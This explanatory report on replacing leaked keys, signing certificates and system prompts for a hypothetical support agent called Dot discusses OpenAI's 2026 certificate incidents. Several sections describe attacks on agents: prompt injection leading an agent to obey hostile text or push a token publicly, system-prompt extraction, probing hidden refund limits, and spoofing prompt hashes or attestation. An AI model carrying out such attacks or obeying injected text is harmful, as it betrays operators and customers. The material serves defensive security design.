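
Keeping everything, on the other hand, can leave Dot under an attacker's control. Otsuka and colleagues describe an agent that follows an attacker's instructions after reading hostile text, while all its credentials remain valid. If Dot is in that state, a new key only gives the attacker new access. Dot's good reputation increases the risk, since partners check a trusted agent less closely. Before issuing the key, Marlow should restart Dot from a clean prompt and remove anything suspicious from its stored memory.

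The best compromise seems to be to keep the agent's record but reset its authority. Dot would keep its name and its complaints but might be limited to refunds of up to £20 for the first week. Zhu and Wang's scheme allows for this because it requires a new decision about permissions for each generation of an agent. Partners shouldn't rely much on the reputation that carries over. Reid and colleagues found no reputation system in use that both resists fake identities and corrects for language models' tendency to give praise more weight than criticism.

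### Many copies with one identity

Otsuka and colleagues point out that someone can run hundreds of copies of an agent on a single credential and have each of them vote or leave a rating. Sharing a credential also helps a thief hide. If Marlow's three hundred Dots share a key, the supplier sees 301 identical Dots after the theft and can't tell which one to refuse.

An issuer can't identify Dot by its behaviour either, because an unmodified copy behaves the same way. It also shouldn't test what an agent remembers, because a thief who has copied Dot's stored conversations can run a Dot that answers any question about them. The issuer should therefore give the new key to Marlow, not to whichever Dot gives the best answers.

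Marlow can avoid most of this by giving each Dot its own key, as SPIFFE does. Secure hardware can tie each key to a particular machine. Otsuka and colleagues accept that this makes copying harder, but they don't think it proves an agent is unique, because an attacker can set up the same protected environment on other machines.

### Who may revoke, and who can object

A signature from a stolen key is poor evidence of who should get the replacement. Suppose someone uses Dot's key to sign a statement that the key has leaked. The signer could be either a thief or Marlow reporting a theft. The key is compromised in both cases, so the issuer should revoke it, but the issuer can't tell from the signature who should get the new one.

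*Vouchsafe* (2026), a design for checking identities offline, lets only the holder of an identity's key withdraw individual statements or "burn" the identity, which ends it permanently. This stops a rival from disabling Dot with a false report, but a thief who has the key can burn Dot's identity too. Burning cancels everything the identity has ever signed, so Marlow would lose Dot's history, and any agent that depended on Dot's endorsement would lose its authority. The thief would also lose access, so this attack is useful for sabotage but not for fraud.

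Letting an issuer or platform revoke an identity solves that problem but makes false reports possible. Suppose a competitor tells the issuer that Dot's key has leaked. The issuer must weigh a £2,000 outage against a possible £40,000 theft, as Marlow did earlier, but on the word of a rival. If the report is unproven, suspending Dot is better than revoking its identity, because the issuer can contact Marlow and restore Dot within the hour if the report is false. The issuer should also record who made the report, or the competitor can send another the next day.

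An appeal needs a reviewer who didn't make the original decision and enough time to hear both sides. *SoK* (2026), a survey of ways to recover keys, includes designs that combine approval by guardians with a challenge window, a period in which others can object before the new key takes effect. An objection signed with the old key shouldn't be enough to block the change, since the thief can sign one. Dot should stay suspended until the window closes, so a long window leaves Marlow without Dot for longer, but a short one may close before anybody notices a fraudulent request.

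### No common issuer

Reid and colleagues reported in August 2026 that agent credentials have no widely trusted issuer. The technical standards are mature, but a credential is of little use if the verifier has no reason to trust its issuer. Companies that run agent platforms can issue credentials to their own agents, but people who host their own agents have no comparable issuer. Let's Encrypt solved a similar problem for websites by issuing free certificates automatically, but Reid and colleagues don't think any single organisation has the authority or funding to do the same for agents. They suggest a standards body with government support, but none has taken this on.

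They also see no reliable way to tell every verifier that an agent's credential is no longer valid. Decentralised systems use short-lived credentials instead, which they consider unsuitable for long-running agents. That seems too pessimistic where renewal is automatic, as with SPIFFE, but the concern is fair for an agent that may be unable to reach its issuer for days.

Researchers, companies and governments who met in Singapore in May 2026 agreed on traceable identity as a principle for managing agents. Partners should be able to check which agent they are dealing with, trace its actions and intervene if it causes harm. The agent's credentials should have a limited scope and lifetime, and it should be unable to pass them to another agent. Developers should announce major changes to a model, such as fine-tuning, so that the companies using it can verify the agent again. If an agent keeps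 running after the user who authorised it has logged out, its operator needs a rule on whether its credentials expire, transfer or require new approval. Marlow could apply the same rule when it replaces Dot's key.

In the United States, NIST began work on agent identity in February 2026. According to Otsuka and colleagues, its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper covering authentication, authorisation, proof of who did what, protection against hostile instructions, and governance. That month, NIST's AI centre started a separate initiative to develop standards letting agents from different companies work together. As of April, the concept paper had not led to any instructions companies could follow. Marlow therefore has to agree with each partner on who may replace Dot's key, what proof they must show and who settles a dispute.

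## Replacing the keys that vouch for models and AI software

Replacing Dot's own key stops a thief from ordering parts in Dot's name. Marlow also has keys for signing files, and people keep using those files long after Marlow signs them. Suppose Marlow supplies Dot's model to independent repair shops, which run it on their own computers. Marlow signs the model for the shops and the phone app for its customers. If a thief copies one of these signing keys, Marlow can make a new one in minutes. But every installed copy still carries a signature from the old key, and the thief may have signed files with it too.

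### Signing a model's files

A large model is a folder of files. The weights usually fill several of them, and others hold settings and the tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces the model reads. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a standard way to sign the whole folder at once, developed by the Open Source Security Foundation. For Dot, it works like this:

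1. Marlow's software computes the hash of each file.
2. It writes all the hashes into a list.
3. It signs the list with Marlow's private key and saves the list and signature in a separate file beside the model.
4. A repair shop hashes its own copy of each file, compares the results with the list, and checks the signature on the list with Marlow's public key.

If someone has changed even one weight, the file's hash no longer matches the one in the signed list. Editing the list to hide the change makes its signature check fail.

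Google released the first stable version of the signing software in April 2025 with the chipmaker NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer. Google recommends checking the signature every time a model changes hands, including before further training. Marlow would check the base model's signature before fine-tuning it, then sign the result. This assumes that nobody has tampered with the training machines. If an intruder alters Dot's weights before Marlow signs them, the signature covers the altered weights.

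OMS works with several kinds of key, and how Marlow would replace a stolen one depends on which kind it uses. If it signs with a bare key, which no authority has certified, it has to send every repair shop a new public key and get each shop to delete the old one. If it uses a certificate, the issuing authority can revoke the certificate, with the same delays as on the web. Google recommends a different method, Sigstore, because most developers don't want to look after keys or replace stolen ones.

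### Sigstore's ten-minute certificates

Sigstore is a free service that lets people sign software without keeping a signing key. Sigstore's *Security model* explains the process. Suppose a Marlow engineer signs Dot's model on a Tuesday morning:

1. The engineer's software creates a key pair in memory, and the engineer logs in through an account with a company such as Google or GitHub.
2. At 10:00, Sigstore's certificate authority checks the login and issues a certificate that links the engineer's email address to the public key. It lasts ten minutes, and the authority records it in a public log.
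3. The software signs the list of hashes with the private key, which it never writes to disk.
4. At 10:04, it sends the signature and certificate to a second public log, which returns a signed record of the time. The software then discards the private key.

When a repair shop checks the model, it confirms that the certificate names the right engineer and is in the public log, and that the signature was made between 10:00 and 10:10.

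A thief who breaks into the engineer's laptop that afternoon won't find a signing key. The engineer's login is more useful to the thief, who can use it to get new certificates, much as they could use an enrolment key to register new Dots. Sigstore's *Threat Model* leaves dealing with stolen accounts to the companies that run the logins and advises users to protect their accounts with a second factor, such as a hardware key.

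Sigstore does make such a theft easier to detect. Someone with an ordinary signing key can sign files on their own computer without leaving a record. A repair shop rejects a Sigstore signature that isn't in the public log, so Marlow can search the log for signatures its engineers didn't make. Marlow has to do this itself because Sigstore doesn't monitor the log for its users, though it provides a free program for doing so.

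### Withdrawing a signed model

Short-lived certificates protect websites because a browser compares the expiry date with today's date. When a repair shop checks the signature on Dot's model, it compares the expiry date with the date of the signature instead, because otherwise the model would fail verification ten minutes after Marlow released it.

Suppose a thief controls the engineer's account for an hour and signs a tampered copy of Dot. Marlow recovers the account the same day, and by then the thief's certificate has expired. The tampered model still passes the check years later, because the thief signed it while the certificate was valid. Marlow can't delete the signature from the log, because nobody can remove entries. To withdraw the model, Marlow has to change what the repair shops accept.

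| Remedy | What the repair shops then reject | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Deny list | The files whose hashes Marlow lists | Misses tampered files that Marlow hasn't found |
| Minimum version | Every earlier release | A thief who can still sign can use a higher version number |
| New verification policy | Everything signed with the old key or account | Also rejects genuine models until Marlow signs them again |

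A deny list is enough if Marlow has found every bad signature in the log and secured the account. The thief could change one more weight to get a hash that isn't on the list, but could no longer sign the result.

A minimum version is more useful against a genuine old release that turns out to have a flaw. Marlow has to sign the version number along with the release, or a thief could edit it. OMS has a section for such extra information, but Maruseac and colleagues wrote in June 2025 that support for it was still to come. Marlow can put the number in one of the signed files instead.

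If a thief has copied an ordinary signing key, Marlow can't know what the thief has signed with it, so it needs a new verification policy. Marlow should sign all its good models with a new key first, then tell the shops to stop accepting the old one.

Sigstore has a more precise method for its own keys. When its administrators revoke a stolen key, they can state when the theft happened, and verifiers continue to accept signatures made before then. This avoids having to re-sign everything, but a thief can backdate signatures, so verifiers need an independent record of when each one was made, which Sigstore's public log provides.

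None of these remedies works until the shops receive the new rule and check their files again. A shop that verified Dot only at installation will keep running the tampered copy. Sigstore leaves each verifier to decide how to handle revocation, so Marlow should build the check into the software that loads the model. That software could download the deny list every day and refuse to start Dot if the list is more than a week old.

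Compressed copies of a model are harder to withdraw. A shop with a small computer might store each of Dot's weights with fewer digits, which changes the hashes of the weight files, so Marlow's signature no longer matches them. Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, proposes a signed record that links a compressed model to the original and states how much each layer changed. An unusually large change could indicate tampering. If the shops sent these records to Marlow, it could also find the compressed copies of a model it had withdrawn.

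### Stolen models with valid signatures

A thief who copies Dot's model can also copy its signature file, and the stolen model then passes every check because the files are Marlow's and nobody has changed them. The signature shows where a model came from and that it is intact, but not whether the person running it has permission.

The signature may even help the thief, since a buyer can use it to confirm that the stolen model is genuine. OMS hashes each file separately, so a buyer can also check part of a model. The intruders at Fireworks reached incomplete weights. If the owner had signed those weights with OMS, a buyer could have verified each complete file among them.

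Revoking the signature would at most make the stolen copy harder to pass off to companies that check signatures. If the weights turned up without a signature, Marlow would have to recognise its model by its behaviour.

### OpenAI's first replacement

OpenAI had to replace the certificate for its Mac apps twice in the spring of 2026. Before a Mac first opens an app from the web, it checks the developer's signature, which relies on a certificate from Apple. It also checks that Apple has notarized the app, which means the developer sent Apple the finished app and Apple scanned it for malware and approved it.

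On 31 March, attackers released a malicious version of Axios, a code library that many programs use. OpenAI used an automated job to sign its Mac apps, and that job downloaded and ran the malicious version. The job had access to the signing certificate and notarization credentials for ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex and the web browser Atlas. *OpenAI flags software supply chain scare* (2026), from the unrelated news site Axios, explains that hackers with this access could have made fake OpenAI apps that devices would accept as real.

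OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (10 April 2026) concludes that the malware probably didn't get the certificate, partly because of when the job loaded the certificate. OpenAI treated it as stolen anyway. By the post's date, OpenAI had released new versions of its apps with a new certificate and was working with Apple to block any further notarization under the old one. But it scheduled the old certificate's revocation for 8 May, four weeks after the post.

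OpenAI delayed revoking the certificate because revocation would affect genuine apps as well as fakes. Once new notarization had stopped, a Mac would block a new fake by default, while apps that Apple had already approved would keep working. Revoking the certificate could stop the approved apps from opening, and OpenAI wanted users to have time to update from inside the app first. It promised to revoke the certificate sooner if it found any misuse.

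OpenAI reviewed every notarization under the old certificate and recognised them all. This is good evidence that nobody got Apple's approval for a fake app, but the review wouldn't have found an app that a thief had signed without sending it to Apple. A user could still have opened such an app by overriding the Mac's warning.

### What happened on 8 May

The first revocation seems to have happened on time. In *macos deleted my chatgpt Atlas*, Matiello11 (2026) posted a message on 10 May from a Mac that had refused to open an Atlas installer because it "contains malware". AppleInsider's *If your Mac is saying the ChatGPT app is malware* (2026), published two days later, describes similar reports from users around the world. According to heise's *Alleged malware*, the German outlet's own editors saw this happen with Atlas. When a developer complained on Apple's forum in *Apple trashed CODEX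 this morning*, an Apple support employee replied with a link to OpenAI's notice.

OpenAI had warned that old versions might stop working and that Macs might block new downloads and first-time launches. But Macs also moved installed apps to the Trash, sometimes right after a restart, and wrongly told users that the apps contained malware. Reinstalling the current version from OpenAI's website solved the problem. OpenAI had put notices in its apps before the deadline, but heise suspects that not everyone saw them.

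Those false warnings can also lead people to fake installers, because someone whose Mac has just deleted ChatGPT will probably search the web for a new copy. Marlow should publish the exact wording of any such warning in advance, along with the address of the genuine download.

### The replacement leaks too

On 11 May, three days after the planned revocation, attackers compromised TanStack, another widely used code library (OpenAI, quoted in 9to5Mac's *PSA*, 2026). The malware reached two OpenAI employees' computers and, from there, some of the company's internal code repositories. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), published on 13 May, confirms that the attackers took some credentials from these repositories, which also contained signing certificates. It lists the signing keys for Windows, macOS, iOS and Android as affected, but doesn't say outright that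 the certificates were stolen.

The new certificate from April lasted about a month. People who had just updated their Mac apps because of Axios had to update them again by 12 June.

In March, OpenAI's signing job requested a component by a movable label, which can point to a different version from one day to the next, and accepted packages that had only just been published. After the Axios attack exposed this weakness, OpenAI began to introduce a minimum age for new packages, which gives others time to discover malware in them. The two employees' computers hadn't received this setting yet.

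OpenAI again blocked new notarization, found no misuse and gave the same reasons for waiting. It is less clear whether OpenAI revoked the certificate on 12 June. Onizuka (2026) warned in *ChatGPT sur Mac* that evening that old versions would stop working overnight, but this was a prediction. An auditor could confirm the revocation by checking the old certificate's status with Apple, which issued it.

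| | Axios incident | TanStack incident |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 31 March 2026 | 11 May 2026 |
| OpenAI's announcement | 10 April | 13 May |
| Planned revocation | 8 May | 12 June |
| Time from exposure to planned revocation | 38 days | 32 days |
| Evidence of revocation | Macs were rejecting old apps by 10 May | A warning on the day, but no confirmation |

Companies that set a minimum version for these apps need to read the two notices carefully. The April notice lists the first versions with the new certificate, which were safe to keep at the time, while the May notice lists the last versions with the old certificate, which users had to replace. The May notice gives 1.2026.118 for ChatGPT, but AppleInsider's *Another OpenAI hack puts ChatGPT Mac users on an update deadline* gives 1.2026.125. Checking which certificate an app carries is safer than relying on its version number.

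### Revoking at once or after a transition

OpenAI's delay in revoking its certificate after the Axios incident was reasonable. The theft was unlikely, and the block on notarization gave most of the protection of a revocation without breaking anyone's apps. If a thief did have the certificate, they had at most ten days before the announcement to get a fake app notarized, instead of the 38 days they would have had without the block.

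The case for waiting was weaker in May, when OpenAI knew that attackers had taken credentials. OpenAI's argument also applies only to Macs. Windows doesn't require Microsoft's approval for apps from the web, so a thief with the Windows key could have signed a fake app alone. The May notice says Windows users don't need to do anything and gives no date for revoking the Windows certificate.

A company that lets its Macs run only approved apps can block OpenAI's old certificate before OpenAI's deadline if it approves apps by the certificate's hash. It can update its Macs and remove the old hash on the day of the announcement, which has the same effect for its own staff as an immediate revocation. OpenAI has a help page with the values companies should use to approve its apps, including its Team ID, a code that identifies OpenAI as the developer and is the same in both certificates. A company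 that approves apps by Team ID may not need to change its settings, but it can't distinguish the old certificate from the new one.

Marlow's repair shops have nothing like notarization. If Marlow's signing key leaks and Marlow announces a four-week transition to a new one, the shops will accept tampered models signed by the thief throughout those four weeks. Marlow can solve this by using its new key to sign and publish a list of the hashes of every model it has released. During the transition, the shops would accept the old key only for models on the list. If Marlow has kept reliable records of its releases, it could publish the list within hours.

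Without such a second check, Marlow should revoke the key at once, even if some shops lose Dot for a day. Each extra week of transition also helps fewer people. If half of the remaining users update each week, one in sixteen still has the old version after four weeks. Another four weeks would reduce this to one in 256 but expose everyone for twice as long.

### How hardware vouches for a running model

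A repair shop can check Dot's files because it has them. A company that sees only the answers from Marlow's servers has to rely on hardware attestation, a statement signed by the server's processor about what the server is running.

Some processors and AI chips can run a program in a protected area of memory, which the server's operator isn't supposed to be able to read or change. Suppose an insurer uses Dot to assess claims for broken washing machines and wants proof that Marlow hasn't switched to a cheaper model:

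1. The chip's maker builds a secret into the chip and certifies an attestation key for it.
2. When Marlow's program starts in the protected area, the chip computes the program's hash.
3. The program loads Dot's weights and computes their hash.
4. The insurer sends a random number. The chip signs a statement, called a quote, that contains this number, both hashes and the version of the chip's own software.
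5. The insurer checks the signature and the maker's certificate, then compares the hashes with the ones it expects.

The chip vouches only for the program, which in turn vouches for the weights. The insurer therefore has to know what the program does, for instance by having an expert read its source code, build it and compare the hash. If the program didn't hash the weights, the quote would be the same whichever model the program loaded.

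The quote should also include the public key for the insurer's encrypted connection to the program. Otherwise, Marlow could produce quotes on a server running the promised model and answer the insurer's questions from another server running a cheaper one.

Attestation doesn't show who is running the model. A thief can load Dot's stolen weights on a rented server with the right chip and get a genuine attestation quote with the correct hashes, so the insurer still needs Marlow's certificate to know it is dealing with Marlow.

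### When a chip's attestation key leaks

A thief who has a chip's attestation key can sign false quotes on any computer. They could claim to run Dot in a protected area while running a different model in ordinary memory and reading everything the insurer sends. If only one chip's key has leaked and the maker finds out which, it can put that key on a revocation list. A design flaw that exposes the keys of a whole product line is much harder to deal with, because nobody can tell which keys a thief has taken, and the maker can't replace millions of chips.

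Intel faced this problem in August 2018, when researchers disclosed Foreshadow, an attack that let them read the protected memory of Intel processors and extract attestation keys. Intel couldn't change the secrets built into chips it had already sold, but its processors derive their working keys from both the built-in secret and the security version of the chip's internal software. Intel released an update with a higher version number, so an updated chip could prove it had the fix and receive a new attestation key. This worked because the built-in secrets had stayed safe, so a thief with the old key couldn't derive the new one.

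After such an update, several parties have work to do:

- **The server's operator** installs the update, restarts the machine and obtains the new attestation key.
- **The verifier** downloads the maker's current list of safe versions and stops accepting quotes from older ones.
- **The owner of the program** replaces any passwords or keys that were in the protected memory, since an attacker may have read those too.

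The verifier can easily forget to reject quotes from old versions, because its own systems keep working when it accepts them. If the insurer still accepts them after Marlow updates every server, a thief with an old key can pose as a server that Marlow hasn't updated yet.

Updates don't help against every attack. In October 2025, university researchers published TEE.fail, which extracted attestation keys from fully updated servers using equipment that costs less than $1,000 and connects to the server's memory. Intel and its rival AMD don't include physical attacks among the threats their technology is meant to stop. This is a serious limitation, since whoever runs the server can open the case, and the insurer wants attestation because it doesn't fully trust them. For now, a quote from a large cloud company's guarded data centre is much better evidence than one from a machine in Marlow's own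 office.

### Signing every answer

The insurer may also want to prove months later that Dot gave a particular answer. Sharif proposes that providers sign each model output. The proposal is a draft standard from one small company, dated 31 March 2026, and Sharif says no system in commercial use signed each output at the time.

When Dot answers a question, Marlow's server would hash the question and the answer and put both hashes in a record with the time, a random number, and the model's name and weight hash. It would then sign the record and send the signature with the answer. The insurer would download Marlow's public keys and use them to check the signature. It would also check that the record is less than five minutes old and that it hasn't seen the random number before, so that nobody can pass off an old answer as a new one.

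Sharif uses three levels of keys. A root key, kept in special hardware, lasts for years and signs a key for each family of models. The family key lasts for months and signs a statement linking a particular installation of a model to a third key, which signs that installation's answers. Marlow should replace the third key at least once a month. The statement has a space for a quote from the hardware. Without that quote, the insurer has only Marlow's word that the weight hash in the record belongs to the model that wrote the answer.

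If someone steals the key that signs answers, Marlow removes it from its published keys and posts a signed revocation notice. The insurer must then reject everything signed with that key, including every genuine answer from before the theft, so it could lose proof it needs in a dispute. Sigstore's approach of stating when the theft happened would be better, provided that an independent service records the time of each answer.

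If a thief copies a key on its first day and nobody notices, the thief could use it for about 60 days, even though Marlow would replace its keys monthly. After a routine replacement, Marlow would leave the old key on its list for another 30 days so that customers can check recent answers. The draft doesn't tell customers to refuse new answers signed with the old key during this time.

The draft has other gaps. The record includes the model's version and the name of the installation, but the server doesn't send either with the answer, so the insurer would have to get them elsewhere before it could check the signature. An auditor who applied the five-minute limit would also reject every old answer. Both gaps are easy to correct. A bigger concern is that the draft requires P-256 signatures, which aren't designed to withstand quantum computers. Sharif plans to add post-quantum signatures in a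 later version.

Even a perfect signature would prove less than a customer might think, because anyone who can talk to Dot can ask it to repeat "Marlow owes you £500" and receive a validly signed answer. Sharif acknowledges this risk and suggests limiting the number of requests and including the hash of the question. The hash exposes the trick only if the person checking the answer also has the question and compares it with the hash.

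Signed answers would be most useful between programs that keep complete records, such as Dot and the insurer's claims system. They would do little for a customer who copies Dot's reply into an email, because the signature isn't copied with the text and changing a single character makes the signature invalid. For Marlow, signing the model files and checking them each time Dot starts would cost less and protect more people.

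## Replacing a leaked system prompt

Marlow can sign Dot's model files, but the system prompt is usually stored separately, and a user may get Dot to repeat it. Suppose a customer posts the whole prompt on a forum, including the £80 refund limit, a description of Dot's cheerful manner and the courier's API key. Marlow needs a different response to each, because the key lets a thief use the courier's API, the limit helps people manipulate Dot, and the description helps them imitate Dot.

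### Secrets in the prompt

Marlow has to cancel the key with the courier first, because a thief can use it without going through Dot. The replacement key has to stay out of the new prompt, or the next leak will expose it too. In *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common security risks, recommends keeping such secrets in systems the model can't directly access.

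Marlow should also search the descriptions of Dot's tools, which the model receives along with the prompt. *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM*, a page from the security training company SecureFlag, describes an attacker stealing an API key from a tool definition.

Moving the key from the prompt into another part of the agent's program gives only limited protection, because an attacker can still trick the agent into using it. *SUDP* (2026) describes a coding agent that holds a GitHub token and pushes code to a public repository after reading a file in which an attacker has hidden instructions. The paper's remedy, like Sweeney's key server, keeps the secret away from the agent, which can only propose operations for someone to authorise. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes keeping the agent's keys in hardware, with a separate key for each service and a limited mandate that a person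 signs.

Some secrets in a leaked prompt can't be revoked because no one issued them. If Dot's prompt included plans for a product recall that Marlow was going to announce next month, Marlow can only announce it early or put up with the rumours.

### Rules that help people manipulate the agent

Now that the £80 limit is public, Marlow could lower it to £60, but anyone who tries different amounts will soon find the new limit. If it is a whole number of pounds below £512, nine well-chosen requests are enough to find it, since each can halve the range. More generally, OWASP notes that people can work out many of an agent's rules by using it, even if they never see the wording.

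The lasting fix is to enforce the limit in the order system, which can refuse any refund that is above £80 or has no matching purchase, even if Dot has agreed to it. The limit can stay in the prompt so that Dot doesn't promise more than it can pay.

SecureFlag describes a support agent whose prompt contains a code for premium customers. An attacker who learns the code can pose as a premium customer. Marlow would avoid this by looking up the customer's status in their account after they log in.

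In August, OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its list, which replaces system prompt leakage with a broader entry, Hidden Context Exposure. According to a summary by the security company Invicti, *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the entry also covers tool descriptions, policy documents that the software retrieves for the model, and anything else the model receives but the user doesn't see. Developers should assume people can discover all of it. The severity of a leak ranges from informational to critical, depending on what the hidden text contains and what relies on its secrecy. Dot's leak was serious because of the courier key. Once Marlow has cancelled the key and moved the refund limit into the order system, a leak of the same prompt would be close to informational.

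### Imitation of the persona

Marlow can't revoke a prompt that a fraudster is already using on a fake support page. Giving Dot a new personality could make matters worse, because regular customers would find the fake more familiar than the real Dot.

Otsuka and colleagues point out that a prompt or persona doesn't belong to a single entity the way a fingerprint belongs to a body, so customers need another way to recognise Dot. Marlow can tell them to reach Dot only through its signed app or its own website, and warn them that Dot never asks for card details. Marlow can also report the fake page to the company that hosts it.

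### Developers that publish their prompts

Anthropic has published the system prompts of its Claude apps since August 2024. xAI began publishing those of its chatbot, Grok, in May 2025, after somebody changed one without permission. The prompts still work once published, because a model follows its instructions whether or not the user has read them. Publication also lets outsiders notice when the wording changes, though they have to trust that the published text is the one in use.

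Marlow could write each new prompt as if it were going to publish it. Anything it would have to remove before publishing, such as a password or a rule that works only while it is secret, belongs in another system. A company may still want to keep a prompt private for commercial reasons, particularly if it took months to write.

### Tying a credential to the prompt

Even if the prompt isn't secret, Marlow may want the order system to accept only Dots that run the current one. Goswami (2025), in *Agentic JWT*, proposes an extension to OAuth that identifies an agent by a hash of its prompt, tools and settings. The latest version is Goswami (2026), in *Secure Intent Protocol*, an individual draft submitted to the IETF that expires on 29 December 2026 unless Goswami renews it. For Dot, it would work like this:

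1. Marlow's software combines Dot's name, prompt, tool descriptions and model settings in a fixed format, ignoring differences in spacing, and computes the hash.
2. Marlow sends the same information to the token issuer. The issuer recomputes the hash and registers it.
3. Whenever Dot needs a token, a library in its program computes the hash of the configuration then running and sends it to the issuer.
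4. The issuer compares this hash with the latest one registered for Dot. If they match, it issues a token that contains the hash and lasts about five minutes. Otherwise it refuses.

Changing "£80" to "£60" in the prompt gives a different hash, so Marlow has to register Dot again. By default the hash covers only a tool's name, description and inputs, so an intruder could rewrite the code behind Dot's refund tool without changing the hash. Goswami offers a stricter option that includes the code.

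The draft's written rules and sample program also mistakenly use different field names and formats for the text to be hashed. If Marlow followed the rules and its issuer ran the sample program, they would get different hashes for the same Dot, and the issuer would refuse every request.

*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) instead puts the model's name and version and a hash of the tools into the agent's certificate, but leaves out the prompt. If a coding agent acquires a web browser, its certificate stops working until a person or organisation approves the change. Marlow could reword Dot's prompt without needing a new certificate. But after a leak, the certificate wouldn't show the order system whether a copy of Dot had the old prompt or the new one.

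### Changing Dot's prompt

Suppose Marlow has cancelled the courier key, moved the refund limit into the order system and written a new prompt. Marlow now has to replace the old prompt without cutting customers off.

Under Goswami's draft, the issuer accepts only the latest hash registered under a given name. If Marlow registers the new prompt as Dot's at 14:00, any copy still using the old prompt can't get another token. Tokens last five minutes, so a copy that received one at 13:59 can work until 14:04. A copy that received one at 13:56 can work only until 14:01 and may be cut off while booking a repair.

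For a gentler change, Marlow can register the new prompt under a second name and run both for half an hour:

| Time | What Marlow does | Agents with the old prompt | Agents with the new prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 14:00 | Tests the new prompt | Accepted as dot-1 | Not yet registered |
| 14:00 | Registers dot-2 and sends new customers to it | Accepted | Accepted |
| 14:30 | Revokes dot-1 | Get no new tokens, but can use existing ones until 14:35 at the latest | Accepted |
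| 14:35 | Confirms that the order system refuses dot-1 | Refused | Accepted |

Each token also carries a registration number, so the order system could refuse dot-1 at 14:30 if it checked which registrations Marlow had revoked. Without that check, Deochake notes, revocation in this scheme takes effect only when tokens expire.

The half-hour overlap is reasonable here because the old prompt no longer gives anyone access or money. If people were still using the leaked text to trick Dot into harmful actions, Marlow should register the new prompt under the old name and accept a few interrupted conversations.

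### What the hash can and can't detect

If an intruder edits the prompt on one of Marlow's machines to tell Dot to approve every refund, the library computes a different hash and the issuer refuses the next token request. Marlow learns from the failed request that something has changed. But the hash doesn't change when a customer's message contains hostile instructions, because messages aren't part of the registered configuration.

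The issuer also receives only the hash that the library reports, not the prompt that is running. The leak makes that hash easier to reproduce, because anyone who has Dot's prompt, tool descriptions and settings can compute it. They still can't get a token with the hash alone, since Goswami requires a separate login for token requests. But an intruder who has stolen that login could run any prompt and report the approved hash.

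Goswami addresses this by assuming the library is tamper-proof and having it also report a hash of its own code. But an altered library can report the original's hash. The draft describes the hash as proof of what an agent is running, which is justified only with hardware attestation, and Goswami makes that optional. Goswami's prototype blocked every attack request in its tests and added less than two milliseconds of delay, but those results depend on the same assumption about the library.

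Zhou suggests a check that doesn't rely on an agent's own report. A verifier reruns a sample of the agent's recorded inputs and compares the answers. If all *n* answers match, the verifier can put an upper limit on ε, the share of answers that differ from what the declared agent would have given:

ε ≤ 1 − α^(1/*n*)

Here α is the accepted chance of being wrong. With α = 0.05, 59 matching answers would show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of Dot's answers differ. The check works best with models that give nearly the same answer every time. Zhou compared nine models from seven providers and found that their consistency varied by a factor of 5.8. To use the check on Dot, the verifier would also need a copy of Dot's prompt, which could then leak from the verifier too.

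None of this affects the fraudster with the fake support page. The fraudster's copy of Dot never asks Marlow's issuer for a token, so nobody checks its hash. Goswami requires the issuer to reject a new agent whose hash matches an existing one, to defend against impersonation. But the agent's name is part of the hashed text, so the same prompt under another name has a different hash and passes.

### Whether the new prompt will stay secret

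Marlow should find out how the old prompt leaked before it writes the replacement. If the old prompt leaked from a shared folder, a new prompt in the same folder can leak the same way. The old prompt could also have leaked from the token issuer, which under Goswami's draft stores the full text of every registered prompt.

If Dot revealed the prompt in conversation, the new one could leak the same way. *Whispers in the Machine* (2024) explains that a model receives the developer's instructions and the user's messages as text in the same channel, separated only by special markers. Training encourages the model to prioritize the developer's instructions, but nothing strictly enforces this. Newer models still have this weakness. *SUDP* cites a series of agent safety tests in which agents continued to follow hostile instructions even as the underlying models improved.

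Marlow can add a filter that blocks any answer containing large parts of the prompt. OWASP prefers an independent check like this to instructing the model to keep the prompt secret. But attackers can keep trying, and they need to succeed only once. If the filter and the model together stopped 999 out of every 1,000 attempts, and the attempts were independent, an attacker who tried 1,000 times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The text could then spread without anyone having to extract it from Dot again.

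Replacing a leaked prompt makes sense if it contains secrets or bad rules, but there is little point in rewording a harmless one just because people have read it. The new version may well end up in the public collections of leaked prompts that OWASP's 2025 entry links to.

### Marker phrases

A marker phrase is an unusual string of words that Marlow adds to a prompt to help it recognise a copy. Suppose the website's prompt includes "copper lantern Tuesday" and the one for repair shops includes "velvet harbour nine". If the second phrase turns up on a forum, Marlow knows the text came from the repair shops' version and can start its search there.

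The marker phrase identifies which version leaked but not who took it. A thief who notices it can delete it, and one who paraphrases the prompt will probably remove it by accident. It also helps only after the prompt has leaked. Nakrani, in an online book, ranks such markers below three other defences for sensitive data: keeping it away from the model, giving the model as little of it as possible, and controlling where the model can send it.

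Marlow could make the marker harder to spot by varying ordinary wording, such as "begin" in one copy and "start" in another. Ten such choices give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different versions, enough for each of the three hundred Dots to have its own. A thief with two copies could still compare them and find some of the differences. Each version would also have its own hash. Under Goswami's draft, Marlow would have to register three hundred agents under separate names, because the issuer accepts only the latest hash for each name.

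A fake support page may never display its prompt, so Marlow might not find the phrase by searching the web. Identifying behaviours planted in Marlow's model wouldn't help either if the fake uses a different model. But the company that runs that model may be able to see the prompt, so Marlow can send the company the phrase and ask it to check for a match.

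## How cancelable biometrics replaces an identity based on a fixed trait

Systems that recognise people by a fingerprint, face or iris depend on a permanent trait. A person whose fingerprint leaks can't change the finger the way Marlow can rewrite Dot's prompt in an afternoon, so these systems are a useful comparison for a model whose weights have leaked. Cancelable biometrics is a group of methods for recovering from a biometric leak. The system stores a transformed version of the trait, called a protected template. If the template is stolen, the system replaces it with a new one made from the same trait.

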